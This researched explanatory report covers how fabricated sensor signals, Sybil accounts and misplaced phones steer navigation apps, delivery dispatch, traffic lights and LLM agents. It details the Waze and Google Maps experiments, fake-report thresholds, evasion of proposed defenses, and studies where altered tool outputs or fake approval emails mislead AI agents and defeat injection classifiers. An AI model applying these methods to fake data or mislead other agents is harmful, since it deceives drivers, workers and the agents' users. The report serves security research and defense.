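# Fabricated sensor signals and crowd data used to steer automated planners

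## How automated planners read the world from signals that anyone can produce

An automated planner is any system that chooses actions based on an estimate of the state of the world. Examples include a navigation app that picks the quickest route, a drone's autopilot, a program that trades on news, and a language-model agent that queries a database before it answers. The estimate comes mostly from passive signals, which are data collected as a by-product of what people and things do, such as phone locations, ships' broadcast positions, thermometer readings, and online posts. People don't send these signals as commands to the planner, and usually nobody vouches for their accuracy.

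Automated planners can use phone location data because most people have no reason to fake it. Someone who does have a reason can change what a planner does by faking its inputs, without access to the planner itself. People have done this with phones, satellite signals, weather instruments and news posts.

### From signal to action

A planner receives many signals, so an aggregation step first combines them, often by some kind of averaging. The result goes into a state estimate, which is the planner's working description of the world. The planner computes a plan from this estimate, and a driver, a motor or another program carries it out.

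*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), written by a product manager for the app, explains that Google pools locations from the phones of people who are navigating to work out live traffic conditions. A model then predicts traffic further along the trip by combining these conditions with past patterns. One Northern California freeway, for example, typically runs at 65 mph between 6 and 7 in the morning and at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. If the model predicts bad traffic, the app automatically moves the driver to another road. Google's current developer documentation, *Roads Management Insights concepts*, calls the pooled user data the "most critical source" for its speed readings. Historical data, transport departments and drivers' incident reports supplement it, and roads with few live signals depend more on historical data.

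Now suppose that a main road takes 10 minutes and a side road takes 12. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, write an attack on such a route finder as one addition:

observed travel time = true travel time + false addition

If fake reports make a 10-minute main road appear to take 15 minutes, the app sends drivers down a side road that takes 12. Every driver who follows the app loses two minutes, even though the shortest-path calculation is correct and the driver still wants the fastest route to the same place. Nobody has broken into a server or altered an instruction.

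In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) faked a traffic jam in Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' positions. They ran the unmodified app with fake locations, and the fake jam made Waze switch its recommended route from one that took 3 minutes to one that took 4. Hardening the app's communication protocol would not have stopped them, since they never attacked it.

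A false signal doesn't change the planner's choice, though, unless it changes the ranking of the options. If it adds one minute to the main road instead of five, the main road is still faster, at 11 minutes against 12. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports this threshold in Waze. Congestion alone did not trigger a new route, and the app switched only when the detour's estimated time was shorter.

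Once the false data diverts cars, some of the delay becomes real. In the model that Eghtesad and colleagues use, the true travel time on a road is *f*(1 + *b*(*n*/*c*)^*p*), where *f* is the time on an empty road, *n* the number of cars, *c* the road's capacity, and *b* and *p* set how steeply crowding slows traffic. The diverted cars raise *n* on the side road, so traffic there slows down. Anyone who inspects the data afterwards has to separate the invented delay on one road from the real delay on another.

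Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones work the same way, but with more steps between signal and plan. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, traces errors from the sensor through perception and localization to planning and control. Its main point is that a false reading matters only if it survives every step, including fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. For example, an attacker might add a false object to the data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. An object directly in front of the car would trigger hard braking, but is difficult to fake with current hardware. A moving object at medium range is more feasible. The car's prediction module can extend the object's track into the car's path, and the planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision. So later modules sometimes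 filter out an error and sometimes make it worse.

### What an attacker can fake

An attacker can fake the identities of those who send reports. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants to outweigh the honest ones. Each fake participant's report may look ordinary, even though they all come from the same source. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that a system without a central authority can almost never rule this out.

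Spoofing falsifies the content of a report, such as a position, speed or sensor value. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes spoofed sensor signals as false but physically plausible, and contrasts them with jamming, which disrupts a sensor by interfering with it. Sybil attacks and spoofing often occur together. For example, a simulated vehicle, which is a software client that reports the movements of a nonexistent car, has both a fake identity and fake content.

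Someone can also mislead a planner by putting a device somewhere misleading, without altering the device or its report. An artist in Berlin did this with a handcart full of phones. Phones on a cart can report their true position and speed, so inspecting them will reveal nothing wrong. The error comes from the assumption that a slow phone on a road means a slow car.

The last possibility is to change the physical conditions that a sensor measures. A thermometer in artificially warmed air gives the correct temperature of that air, and a digital signature on the reading would be valid, but the reading is no longer a measurement of the weather.

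### Steering and disruption

An attacker can disrupt a planner by making it perform worse without controlling the outcome, or steer it toward a particular outcome. The attacker in the model of Eghtesad and colleagues is a disrupter because it tries to maximize the total travel time of all vehicles, regardless of which roads fill up.

*Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) defines a steering problem called Force Path. The attacker picks a target path between two points and may lengthen any road in the network, within a fixed total budget, so that the target becomes the shortest path. If the target has length ℓ and must win by a margin δ, every rival path must end up with a length of at least ℓ + δ. The solution that uses the least budget never lengthens any part of the target, because every rival would then have to be longer too.

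Steering drivers onto a chosen road is harder than getting them off one, because the attacker has to add enough delay to every faster road without delaying the chosen one. Suppose the earlier example had a third road of 14 minutes, and no two of the roads shared a segment. An attacker who wants drivers off the 10-minute road needs to add a little over 2 minutes to it, and they will take the 12-minute road. An attacker who wants them on the 14-minute road has to add more than 4 minutes to the 10-minute road and more than 2 to the 12-minute road, three times as much in total. If the attacker leaves out either road, drivers will take that one instead.

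Miller and colleagues proved that an attacker can solve Force Path to any desired precision in polynomial time, by repeatedly finding the shortest remaining rival to the chosen route and requiring that it be longer. In most of their experiments, this method added a quarter to a half less length than a simple greedy one. The problem gets much harder if the attacker can only close roads. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (2022) studies this version, giving the example of someone who diverts traffic over a toll road they own. It proves the problem APX-hard, meaning that (under standard assumptions) no efficient method gets arbitrarily close to the optimal solution.

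These results somewhat overstate what an attacker could do in practice. In Force Path the attacker knows the length of every road and can set exactly how much to add to each. Someone with a few dozen fake phones has neither advantage, and honest reports keep arriving during the attack. But the difference between disrupting a planner and steering it shrinks when there are few options. If a city's only crossings are one bridge and one tunnel, a fake jam on the bridge is enough to steer the planner to the tunnel.

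An attack counts as steering only if the attacker chose the result in advance and got it. Spoofing, which deceives a receiver where jamming only disrupts it, does not always meet that test, because a plausible false position can send a drone off course in a direction that nobody chose.

### How many fakes it takes

How far fake reports shift a planner's speed estimate depends on how the system aggregates them. If twenty honest drivers on a road all report 50 km/h and an attacker adds ten reports of 5 km/h, the mean falls to (20 × 50 + 10 × 5) / 30 = 35 km/h, but the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, stays at 50. With ninety-nine fakes, the mean falls to about 12.6 km/h and the median to 5.

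Real systems may use neither. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same spot on empty roads and found a formula that matched the speeds Waze displayed. It averages the larger group's speed with the plain mean, weighting the first by the size of the larger group and the second by the size of the smaller group. Waze may well have changed its method since, but the formula is a useful example of a rule that favors the majority. The table applies it to the same twenty drivers.

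| Fake reports | Share of all reports | Mean (km/h) | Median (km/h) | Majority-weighted average (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 33% | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| 19 | 49% | 28.1 | 50 | 39.3 |
| 21 | 51% | 27.0 | 5 | 15.7 |
| 99 | 83% | 12.6 | 5 | 6.3 |

As the number of fakes grows, the mean falls gradually. The median does not change until the fakes outnumber the honest drivers, and then it collapses. The majority-weighted average falls less than the mean at first, but it loses more than half its value between 19 and 21 fakes.

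Statisticians describe this with the breakdown point, which Davies and Gather (2005) trace to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) states a version for finite samples that fits the traffic case well. If arbitrary observations are added to *h* good ones to make *n* in total, the bad share is (*n* − *h*)/*n*. The breakdown point is the smallest bad share that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For the mean of *N* good observations it is 1/(*N* + 1), according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), because a single bad value is enough. For the median it is 1/2.

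The definition of breakdown allows the bad value to be anything, so a single fake report can drag the mean of the twenty drivers down to 5 km/h. To do so, it would have to give a speed of −895 km/h, and any filter for impossible speeds would remove it. A single fake at a plausible 5 km/h lowers the mean only to 47.9. An attacker who has to stay plausible therefore needs many reports, which is why fake identities are so valuable.

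Among estimators that shift by the same amount when all the data shift, none has a higher breakdown point than the median's, which is one half. If there are twenty reports of 50 and twenty of 5, there is no way to tell from the numbers alone which group is real. A constant estimate, which ignores the data, has a breakdown point of 1 because false reports can't change it, but it is useless for detecting a traffic jam.

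A median resists fake reports only when most of the reports are honest. Honest drivers who do not run the app contribute no reports, and on an empty road at four in the morning, one fake car is the entire sample. A lone thermometer has no other readings to offset a false one.

### False evidence and prompt injection

When the planner is a language model, false signals are easy to mistake for prompt injection, a better-known attack. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits a model's inability to reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content. In the direct form, the attacker puts instructions into the model's input, for example in a user message. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a webpage, an email or a tool's response that the model reads later. In both forms, the attacker is trying to give the model something new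 to do.

False evidence can mislead an agent without changing its task. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) describe an agent asked to find the store with the highest revenue. The right answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the researchers' software intercepts the result and returns Store A with the same amount. The altered result contains no instruction or error message, the amount is plausible, and the agent keeps trying to answer the user's question. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, alterations of this kind cut the success rate of agents running on a GPT model by 26 to 39 percentage points.

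Other researchers make a similar distinction. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, describe a "fake world" around the agent, in which the attacker controls what the tools return but has no access to the agent's system prompt or weights. They also point out that deferring to outside sources makes a model fabricate less but exposes it to other people's fabrications. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, likewise separates traps that try to make an agent follow an instruction from traps that fabricate evidence.

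Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider a borderline case in which an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is made openly, and the only question is whether the approval is real. A defense that looks for instructions hidden in data would miss a false approval, and one that ignores every outside claim would also ignore real approvals. They tested two existing classifiers on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a clause claiming authority that the user had not granted. The classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

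Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call such emails prompt injection anyway and argue for a wider meaning of the term. For planners in general, the narrower meaning is more useful because false information and hidden instructions need different remedies. Keeping instructions apart from data defends against text that gives orders, but not against a false approval, a wrong store name or ninety-nine slow phones. For those, the planner would need some other evidence of what is true.

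## Simulated vehicles on Waze

Groups at the Technion in Haifa and the University of California, Santa Barbara, have described experiments in which they added simulated cars to Waze. Waze was an appealing subject because it had about 50 million users when Google bought it in June 2013 and let almost anyone contribute.

### Fifteen fake drivers on a campus

When Ben Sinai and colleagues ran their experiment, a new Waze user only had to install the app and press a button to start driving. Registration required an email address, but Waze didn't check that it worked. Waze used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software, when users deleted an account but not when they created one. The Technion group could therefore run copies of the app on simulated phones and use a script to press the buttons. Waze told users that reports from higher-ranked drivers carried more weight, so the group had its fake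 drivers earn points by circulating on campus at ordinary speeds for several hours and reporting obstacles.

Producing a traffic jam took several attempts. Groups of 5, 10 and 15 stationary cars had no effect, probably because real users often open the app before they pull out. Cars that crept along the road didn't work either, because the campus is a low-speed zone and Waze apparently treated slow traffic there as normal. The fake cars had to drive fast for a while first so that their later speed looked like a slowdown. With 15 cars doing this, Waze showed a jam moving at 8 km/h, which stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the cars stopped. This jam made Waze recommend the slower route, which was also 100 meters longer.

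The group had also staggered its drivers' start times and varied their movements to make them look human. The jam still appeared when the group switched these precautions off, so any filter Waze had for machine-like behavior had no visible effect.

Ben Sinai and colleagues used one fake traffic jam to move Waze's recommended route off one road in a small network with few alternatives. Waze then chose the next-best road itself. The experiment shows that an attacker can disrupt a driver's route, but not that an attacker could "completely determine" it, as the paper concludes.

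### A thousand cars on one server

A laptop could run only about ten simulated phones at once, because each uses a lot of memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced them with a short program, described in *Ghost Riders*, the journal version of the Santa Barbara study. They read the messages that the app on their own phone exchanged with Waze, then wrote the program to send the same messages. Encryption didn't prevent this, because it protects messages from outsiders and the attackers owned the phone. One modest server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor. One script could also register 1,000 accounts in a day.

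The team ran its traffic tests on nearly empty rural roads, usually between 3 and 5 in the morning. It scanned constantly for real Waze users and stopped if any came near, which happened twice. A single slow simulated car was enough to make Waze show a jam on an empty road in Texas, and on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated cars drove along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the rest of the test. All 1,000 cars connected from the same internet address, which even a crude filter could have detected.

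Outnumbering honest drivers to fake a jam is harder, and the team could only test it by simulating those drivers too. Three slow fake cars passed a spot every ten minutes, while two fast fake cars stood in for the honest drivers. Waze showed the jam for all 50 minutes of the test.

Invented accidents and roadworks also appeared on Google Maps, without any verification, about two minutes after they appeared on Waze, but fake jams did not. On Waze, a false accident or roadworks report lasted about half an hour unless two users in a row marked it as "not there."

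### What fake cars do to a whole city

These experiments changed routes on the researchers' own devices. Diverting thousands of real drivers would be unethical, so the evidence on city-wide effects comes from simulation.

*On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) uses a traffic model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours. Half of the vehicles use a navigation app that the researchers, from KTH in Stockholm, wrote for the study. The app averages the speeds reported on each road over the last five minutes and sends each user along the fastest route. The fake cars exist only as reports to this app.

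The group first tested the attack on a single victim. On three roads with no other users, one fake car, if slow enough, diverted the victim, and adding more made no difference. On three stretches with honest users, the attack needed 4, 6 and 12 fake cars.

The group then attacked the wider population. It looked for roads that carry many of the shortest routes between other places, and discarded those that drivers could not avoid. It combined six sets of target roads, three attack lengths and three times of day to produce 54 attacks. The largest used 825 fake cars over an hour, with at most 112 active at once.

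On average, the fake cars were about 3% of the app's users, but they were 76% of its users on the target roads. The app estimates a road's speed from reports on that road alone, so an attacker only needs to outnumber the real users on a few streets. Because the fake cars were a majority there, using the median instead of the mean would not have helped.

Drivers who avoided the target roads took 20% longer on average over the stretch where their route differed from the one they would otherwise have taken. The delay was a smaller share of the whole trip. Drivers who still used the target roads showed no clear change. In some of the morning attacks, traffic delayed the diverted drivers less than it would have without the attack.

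A successful attack also gets easier to sustain. As real drivers leave the road, Waze receives fewer genuine speed reports from it, so the attacker needs fewer simulated vehicles. In one hour-long evening attack, the worst-affected road lost 302 users, while another gained 110.

The simulated app was probably easier to fool than a commercial one, because it had no historical speeds to compare with and no filter for suspicious reports. Söderhäll and colleagues write that they know of no commercial service that has deployed a defense against Sybil attacks, though this is difficult to check from outside.

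Fake cars can also disrupt traffic lights. In *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020) simulated junctions where connected cars send their position and arrival time to a roadside receiver. One common type of light stays green as long as cars keep arriving close together, up to a maximum time. Fake arrivals can therefore keep the light green for an empty lane while real cars queue on the cross street.

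The researchers first modeled downtown Montréal between 8 and 9 a.m., using a travel survey and the city's own signal timings. Fake cars added about 23 seconds to the average trip when placed at one junction and 34 seconds when placed at three neighboring junctions. All of these lights were the simple type just described, because Montréal had no network of adaptive lights.

To study adaptive lights, the team switched to an artificial ten-by-ten grid of roads. It trained a controller for three junctions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for shorter delays). The table gives average waiting times around those junctions. All but the first are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

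| Type of control | Fake cars | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lights | No | 154 |
| Learned controller | No | 102 |
| Learned controller | Yes | 200 |
| Learned controller with defense | Yes | about 152 |
| Learned controller with defense | No | about 127 |

The learned controller beat the simple lights by 52 seconds in normal traffic, but under attack it was 45 seconds worse than simple lights that nobody was attacking.

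The defense estimates how much room each lane has for fake cars, without trying to identify them. This room is the lane's maximum flow minus its current flow. The defense then assumes that the attacker will choose the most damaging lane. If lane *i* has room *r*ᵢ and receives weight *w*ᵢ, the damage there is *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. The weights must add up to 1, so the worst-case damage is smallest when this product is the same for every lane, which makes each weight proportional to 1/*r*ᵢ. With two lanes that have room for 10 and 30 more cars a minute, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The controller then multiplies the number of cars in each lane by that lane's weight.

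The defense also discounts real cars, so it adds about 25 seconds when there is no attack. It saves about 48 seconds during one. On these figures, leaving it on permanently saves time overall only if the lights are under attack more than a third of the time. Al Mallah and colleagues suggest that a city could switch it on when it suspects an attack, but the city would then need a way to detect one.

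The delays may be somewhat inflated. The team injected its fake cars into the traffic simulator, where a car normally takes up road space, so some of the extra waiting could come from the fake cars crowding the roads. The KTH group avoided this problem by recording its fake trips in an empty copy of the city and feeding only the reports into the main simulation.

### How Waze responded

The Santa Barbara group tried to alert Waze before first writing up its results in November 2014. Several contacts at Google failed to reach Waze before one passed the message on. The group later noticed that the app had begun to report users' locations only while they were driving. Waze gave energy saving as the reason in its documentation.

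Waze responded faster after an April 2016 news story about privacy, for which the Santa Barbara group tracked a reporter for three days with her permission. Waze showed its users where other drivers were, so ghost riders could be used to track people as well as to fake traffic. In one test in Los Angeles, they captured 16 of the 18 positions that a target sent. Ben Sinai and colleagues at the Technion had found a similar weakness, and in an extended version of their paper they report collecting about 200,000 sightings of some 30,000 users in two months.

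Waze announced within a day that it had added safeguards to "prevent ghost riders from affecting system behavior," according to Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack that let researchers track users' movements*. Ben Zhao, who led the Santa Barbara team, replied that Waze had only disguised the format of its messages and that simulated phones would still work. Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users after it was 'fixed'* reports that one of his students decoded the new format in a day, which let the team track people with ghost cars again.

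Waze then began working with the researchers directly. It stopped revealing the exact second each account was created, which had served as a permanent identifier. It also required users to pass a text-message check before they could see identifying information about nearby drivers. The researchers passed this check with a temporary phone number.

Most of these changes made it harder to track people. Only the disguised messages and the text-message check also made fake cars harder to run, and the group got past both. The group's published follow-up checks concern tracking, so they don't show whether a fake jam would still have worked.

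### Letting phones vouch for each other

Waze could have compared a driver's reports with other evidence. The table lists checks that the two Waze groups discuss, along with some from *Fridges on the Highway* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020), a paper on false traffic data in navigation apps.

| Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user has a working phone number | Temporary numbers are easy to get |
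| The internet address belongs to a mobile carrier | An attacker can send the traffic through a mobile data plan |
| The phone is connected to a cell antenna near its reported position | It depends on the carrier, which may charge for it |
| The phone's motion sensors match its reported movement | An attacker can fake the sensor readings too |
| The road did not become congested implausibly fast | It takes heavy computation and intrudes on privacy |
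| Other users rate the source as reliable | Fake users can vouch for each other |
| Road sensors run by the city show the same traffic | It is expensive, and someone could tamper with the sensors |

The check against cell antennas looks the strongest, because an attacker would need SIM cards and equipment near the target road. Discarding reports that contradict each other would be risky because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker could then shut the service down by sending contradictory ones.

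Wang and colleagues proposed something different, which relies on meetings between phones. It works in five steps:

1. When two phones report positions close to each other, Waze's server tells one of them to broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name.
2. The other phone sends back the name it received. Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct answer is evidence that the phones are close together.
3. The server records the meeting as a co-location edge, a link between the two accounts. Repeated meetings make the link stronger. Over time the links form a network called a proximity graph.
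4. A few trusted places, such as hotels with known Wi-Fi networks, also join the graph. A phone gets a link to one by connecting through its network while reporting a matching position.
5. An algorithm called SybilRank spreads trust outward from these places along the links, and ranks every account by the trust it receives relative to its number of links.

A simulated car has no radio, so it can't link directly to a real driver's phone. It can link only to other simulated cars and to any physical phones the attacker carries around. A thousand simulated cars may have thousands of links among themselves, but all the trust they receive must pass through those few phones. SybilRank stops spreading trust after a small number of steps, before much of it reaches them. If it continued indefinitely, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of links, and the ranking would no longer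 separate real accounts from fake ones.

In tests with real cars on a highway at about 65 mph, the second phone received the name by radio 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 meters apart, and less than 10% of the time when they were more than 140 meters apart.

The researchers tested the detection part only in simulation, with 10,000 honest users, 1,000 fake cars and 10 trusted places. They measured how often a randomly chosen fake ranked below a randomly chosen honest user. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If all the fakes depended on one physical phone, the score stayed above 0.98, even when that phone had 50,000 links to honest users. The attacker needed at least 500 phones to bring the score down to 0.5. To hide 3,000 fakes partly, with a score below 0.75, the attacker needed 500 phones and 60,000 links, or 120 meetings per phone.

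The method is weaker against small attacks. With 20 fake vehicles behind one very well-connected phone, the score was 0.90. The Technion group needed only 15 fake vehicles, and on an empty road one is enough. The method limits how far an attacker can multiply a few phones into a crowd, so it helps little when the attack doesn't need a crowd.

It also depends on adoption, because two drivers can form a link only if both have the feature switched on. If 30% of users do, only about 9% of random meetings can count. The simulation began with a graph in which 99.9% of users were already connected. The researchers had no real data on who meets whom, and they warn that the numbers could differ from city to city. They suggest giving less weight to speed reports from drivers without links, such as new users, but on a quiet rural road these may be the only honest reports.

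The loss of privacy seems moderate. The random names stop bystanders from recognizing a phone, and Waze already stores a history of users' journeys, according to its current privacy policy. Waze could infer many meetings from that history. But a proximity graph would be stronger evidence of who was near whom, and somebody might steal it or demand it in court.

Attackers could also buy phones. At $50 each, 500 phones would cost $25,000, and someone would have to drive them around. That would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a business with a lot to gain. Raponi and colleagues also describe attackers who use malware to take over other people's phones, which would come with genuine links.

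The figure of 500 phones also depends on each phone being used to verify only one account. The Wi-Fi test shows that some phone nearby received the name, but that phone could pass the name on to hundreds of fake accounts reporting the same location. The server could limit how many accounts may answer from one place, but this could also block real drivers in a traffic jam, where hundreds of phones are close together.

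### What Waze and Google check now

A more direct defense is device attestation, in which a phone proves that it is a genuine phone running the genuine app. On Android, an app can request this through Google's Play Integrity service, which examines evidence from the device and returns a signed verdict that the app's server can verify. On Android 13 and later, the service uses security signals from the phone's hardware, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. Google (2025) also offers some developers protection that makes their apps harder to modify and redistribute.

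Strictly enforced attestation would have stopped both Waze experiments as they were run. BlackBerry, which supports Play Integrity in its software, warns developers that a protected app won't run on a simulated Android phone because attestation fails. The Santa Barbara scripts didn't use a phone. To pass attestation, an attacker would need at least one real device, and the server would have to prevent that device from attesting for many accounts.

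Some location-based apps openly require attestation. Niantic Spatial announced that from June 2024, Android users would have to pass the strictest of three Play Integrity levels to log in to its game Ingress. Such a rule also shuts out honest people whose phones can't pass, which would leave a traffic app with fewer honest reports to outweigh the false ones.

Waze's public rules for users are much looser. Nobody has to register, and *Register your guest account* explains how guests can register later. Someone who has trouble verifying an email address can continue as a guest. Since June 2020, users have not been able to log in with a phone number.

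Waze may still run many checks that outsiders can't see. According to its privacy policy, it collects device identifiers, internet addresses and sensor data, and may use information to detect abuse. This data would allow several of the checks in the table above. The policy also says that Waze shares de-identified location and route data with Google's other mapping products, partly to improve their speed information. The fake jams in the Santa Barbara tests appeared only on Waze, but fake trips today might also affect Google Maps if nothing filters them out first.

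Neither Waze nor Google Maps has made public whether it requires attestation before using a phone's speed reports, or what it does with reports from a phone that fails. They also haven't disclosed whether reports from guests count for less than those from registered users, or whether they have ever tried co-location edges. Companies have a reason to keep such details from attackers, but without them outsiders can't tell how well the 2014 and 2016 attacks would work now.

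Even strict attestation would miss some false data, because it verifies the phone and the app but not the location. A genuine phone that receives a false satellite signal would pass, and so would the phones in the Berlin artist's handcart.

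## False phone density on Google Maps and in delivery dispatch

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert released a video of 99 smartphones rolling through Berlin in a small red cart. As the cart moved along streets with hardly any cars, Google Maps changed them from green to red. Google Maps estimates traffic from the number and speed of phones in a place, so it showed the cart of phones as congestion.

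### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam around him although he could see no cars. The marchers' phones had apparently produced the false jam, and he decided he could do the same with only the phones, as he explains in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020).

Weckert took more than a year to collect the phones. Manufacturers and shops refused to take part, and he couldn't afford to buy that many. He borrowed phones from friends, along with their SIM cards and Google accounts, and rented others for the day from firms that supply businesses and conferences. Each phone had its own SIM card and account and ran Google Maps in navigation mode. Weckert later said that navigation mode may have been unnecessary, which fits what he saw at the demonstration, where probably few marchers were using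 it.

According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, Weckert told the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine that the cart often had to go up and down the same street before the map showed a jam. If the cart stopped, no jam appeared. If a car using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map.

Google hasn't explained either effect. The first makes sense because a stationary phone is poor evidence of traffic. It could be in a parked car or on a café table, and if Google counted such phones, streets with busy cafés would look jammed. The Technion group found that Waze seemed to ignore stationary cars too.

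The passing car, which Weckert says turned the street green, is more surprising. Suppose the 99 phones move at 4 km/h and the car at 50. The mean speed is then about 4.5 km/h and the median is 4, so neither would turn the street green. Google must have used something other than a plain mean or median of all the phones. It may have counted phones that move together as one vehicle, as it would need to do for a bus full of passengers. Or it may have given more weight to fast reports, because slow ones can come from pedestrians and cyclists. Both explanations are guesses, and the only evidence for the observation is Weckert's word. But if either explanation is right, most of the 99 phones were redundant, and the cart mainly needed an empty street. Android Authority reports that others have since produced a jam with as few as 20 phones.

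At first, some reporters wondered whether the video was fake, but Google did not dispute the video in its reply. The company said it could already tell cars from motorcycles in some countries, such as India and Egypt, but joked that it hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon." A Google Maps engineer wrote that he believed the stunt was possible, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). Weckert kept the date of the performance secret so that Google could not find the accounts in its data and punish his friends.

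There is much less evidence that the cart affected drivers. Weckert writes in the caption to *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020) that turning a street red sends cars onto another route. Traffic Technology Today's *Performance artist creates false Google Maps traffic jam alert* states as fact that the app diverted nearby drivers. Neither gives a number or an example of a driver who changed course. By Weckert's own account, a single passing car could clear the jam, so the trick worked best where there were almost no drivers to divert. Weckert made Google's traffic estimate wrong for a street he chose, but it is unknown whether this changed any driver's route.

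### Why genuine phones are no reassurance

Device attestation would not have helped Google, because all 99 phones could have passed it. They had working SIM cards and real Google accounts, and they reported their true positions and speeds. Even co-location edges, the links between phones that come near each other, would have made phones look genuine if their owners normally carried them among other drivers.

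A useful check would have to analyze the phones as a group. Cars in a standing queue take up roughly 7 meters each, so 99 of them would fill almost 700 meters of a single lane. The cart held all 99 phones within about a meter. Satellite positioning errors blur that difference but are far too small to hide it.

But Google can't just discard such clusters, because a bus also puts dozens of phones in one place. It could count each cluster as one vehicle, but the cart would then appear as one slow vehicle on an empty street, which was enough to fool Waze. Telling carts from cars by how they move might work better, as Google says it already does for motorcycles, but a person pulling a cart at walking pace moves a lot like a car in heavy traffic.

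### Phones in trees

Later in 2020, people in the Chicago suburbs placed real phones in misleading positions to win jobs on Amazon Flex, an app for people who make deliveries in their own cars. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) describes phones hanging from trees outside Amazon delivery stations and branches of Whole Foods, a grocery chain that Amazon owns.

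Most Flex routes last two to four hours, and drivers can schedule them in advance. The phones in the trees were meant to catch Instant Offers, which are fast deliveries that take 15 to 45 minutes. An automated dispatcher uses drivers' phones to detect who is nearby, and a driver who gets an offer has a few minutes to accept it. In an area with good cell coverage and plenty of Wi-Fi, the dispatcher could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. A phone in a tree by the door would get the offer before a driver parked a block away. Drivers had synced their own phones with the ones in the tree and waited close by. They seem to have combined this with software that constantly checked for new offers, which gave them a further split-second lead.

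Faking a traffic jam on a busy road takes enough phones to outweigh those of the real drivers. A dispatcher that favors the nearest driver is much easier to fool, because it doesn't average data from many phones. If three honest drivers are waiting 100, 150 and 300 meters from the pickup door and a phone is hung 6 meters from it, the phone gets the offer, and it would even if a thousand honest drivers were waiting farther away.

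The organizers hung several phones anyway. Chetan Sharma, a wireless industry consultant, told Bloomberg that they probably wanted to spread the work over several Flex accounts, since Amazon would easily notice one device that took every order.

Drivers who watched the trees believed that an unidentified person or group was charging others for access, which Amazon's policies forbid. The drivers who paid got more deliveries, at around $15 each. Some of them may not have qualified for Flex, for example because they lacked a valid license or the right to work in the United States. One source described a possible arrangement in which an eligible person accepts a route at $18 an hour and pays someone else $10 an hour to drive it. *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees* (Roberts, 2020) treats the remaining $8 as the organizer's cut. In Bloomberg's version, the $8 goes to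 the eligible person who accepted the route, who may or may not have been the organizer.

The scheme hurt drivers who waited honestly, at a time when US unemployment was above 10% and ride-hailing work had dried up. Several said that offers had become scarce. Amazon probably lost little because its orders still went to someone near the store, which may be one reason the scheme lasted for weeks despite drivers' complaints. The scheme is a clear case of steering because the dispatcher sent particular orders to the accounts the organizers wanted.

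The advantage seems to have ended within days of Bloomberg's September 1 report. *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, also from Bloomberg, quotes drivers around the country who said they were suddenly getting offers several miles from the nearest Whole Foods. One said that the phones near a Chicago-area store had disappeared, along with the people who lurked there. Amazon declined to say whether it had done anything. But a driver in Tennessee who lived next door to a Whole Foods, and used to receive offers every morning, stopped getting them. Banning dishonest accounts would not have affected this driver, so Amazon more likely changed the dispatch rule.

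A person familiar with the system said that a few lines of code would fix the problem. Amazon could create a "dead zone" around each store and make offers to drivers within a few miles but not to anyone right outside. Amazon wouldn't need to work out which phones are in trees, but deliveries would be slower because the work would go to people who are farther away. The same person said that executives had discussed spreading the work among more drivers when they designed the system, but that quick delivery was the highest priority.

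A dead zone would not be enough if the dispatcher still chose the nearest phone outside it, because the organizers could move their phones to a tree at the edge of the zone. Amazon would also have to make closeness matter less among eligible drivers, for instance by choosing among them at random, although someone with ten accounts would still have ten chances to be chosen.

### Crowds with no phones at all

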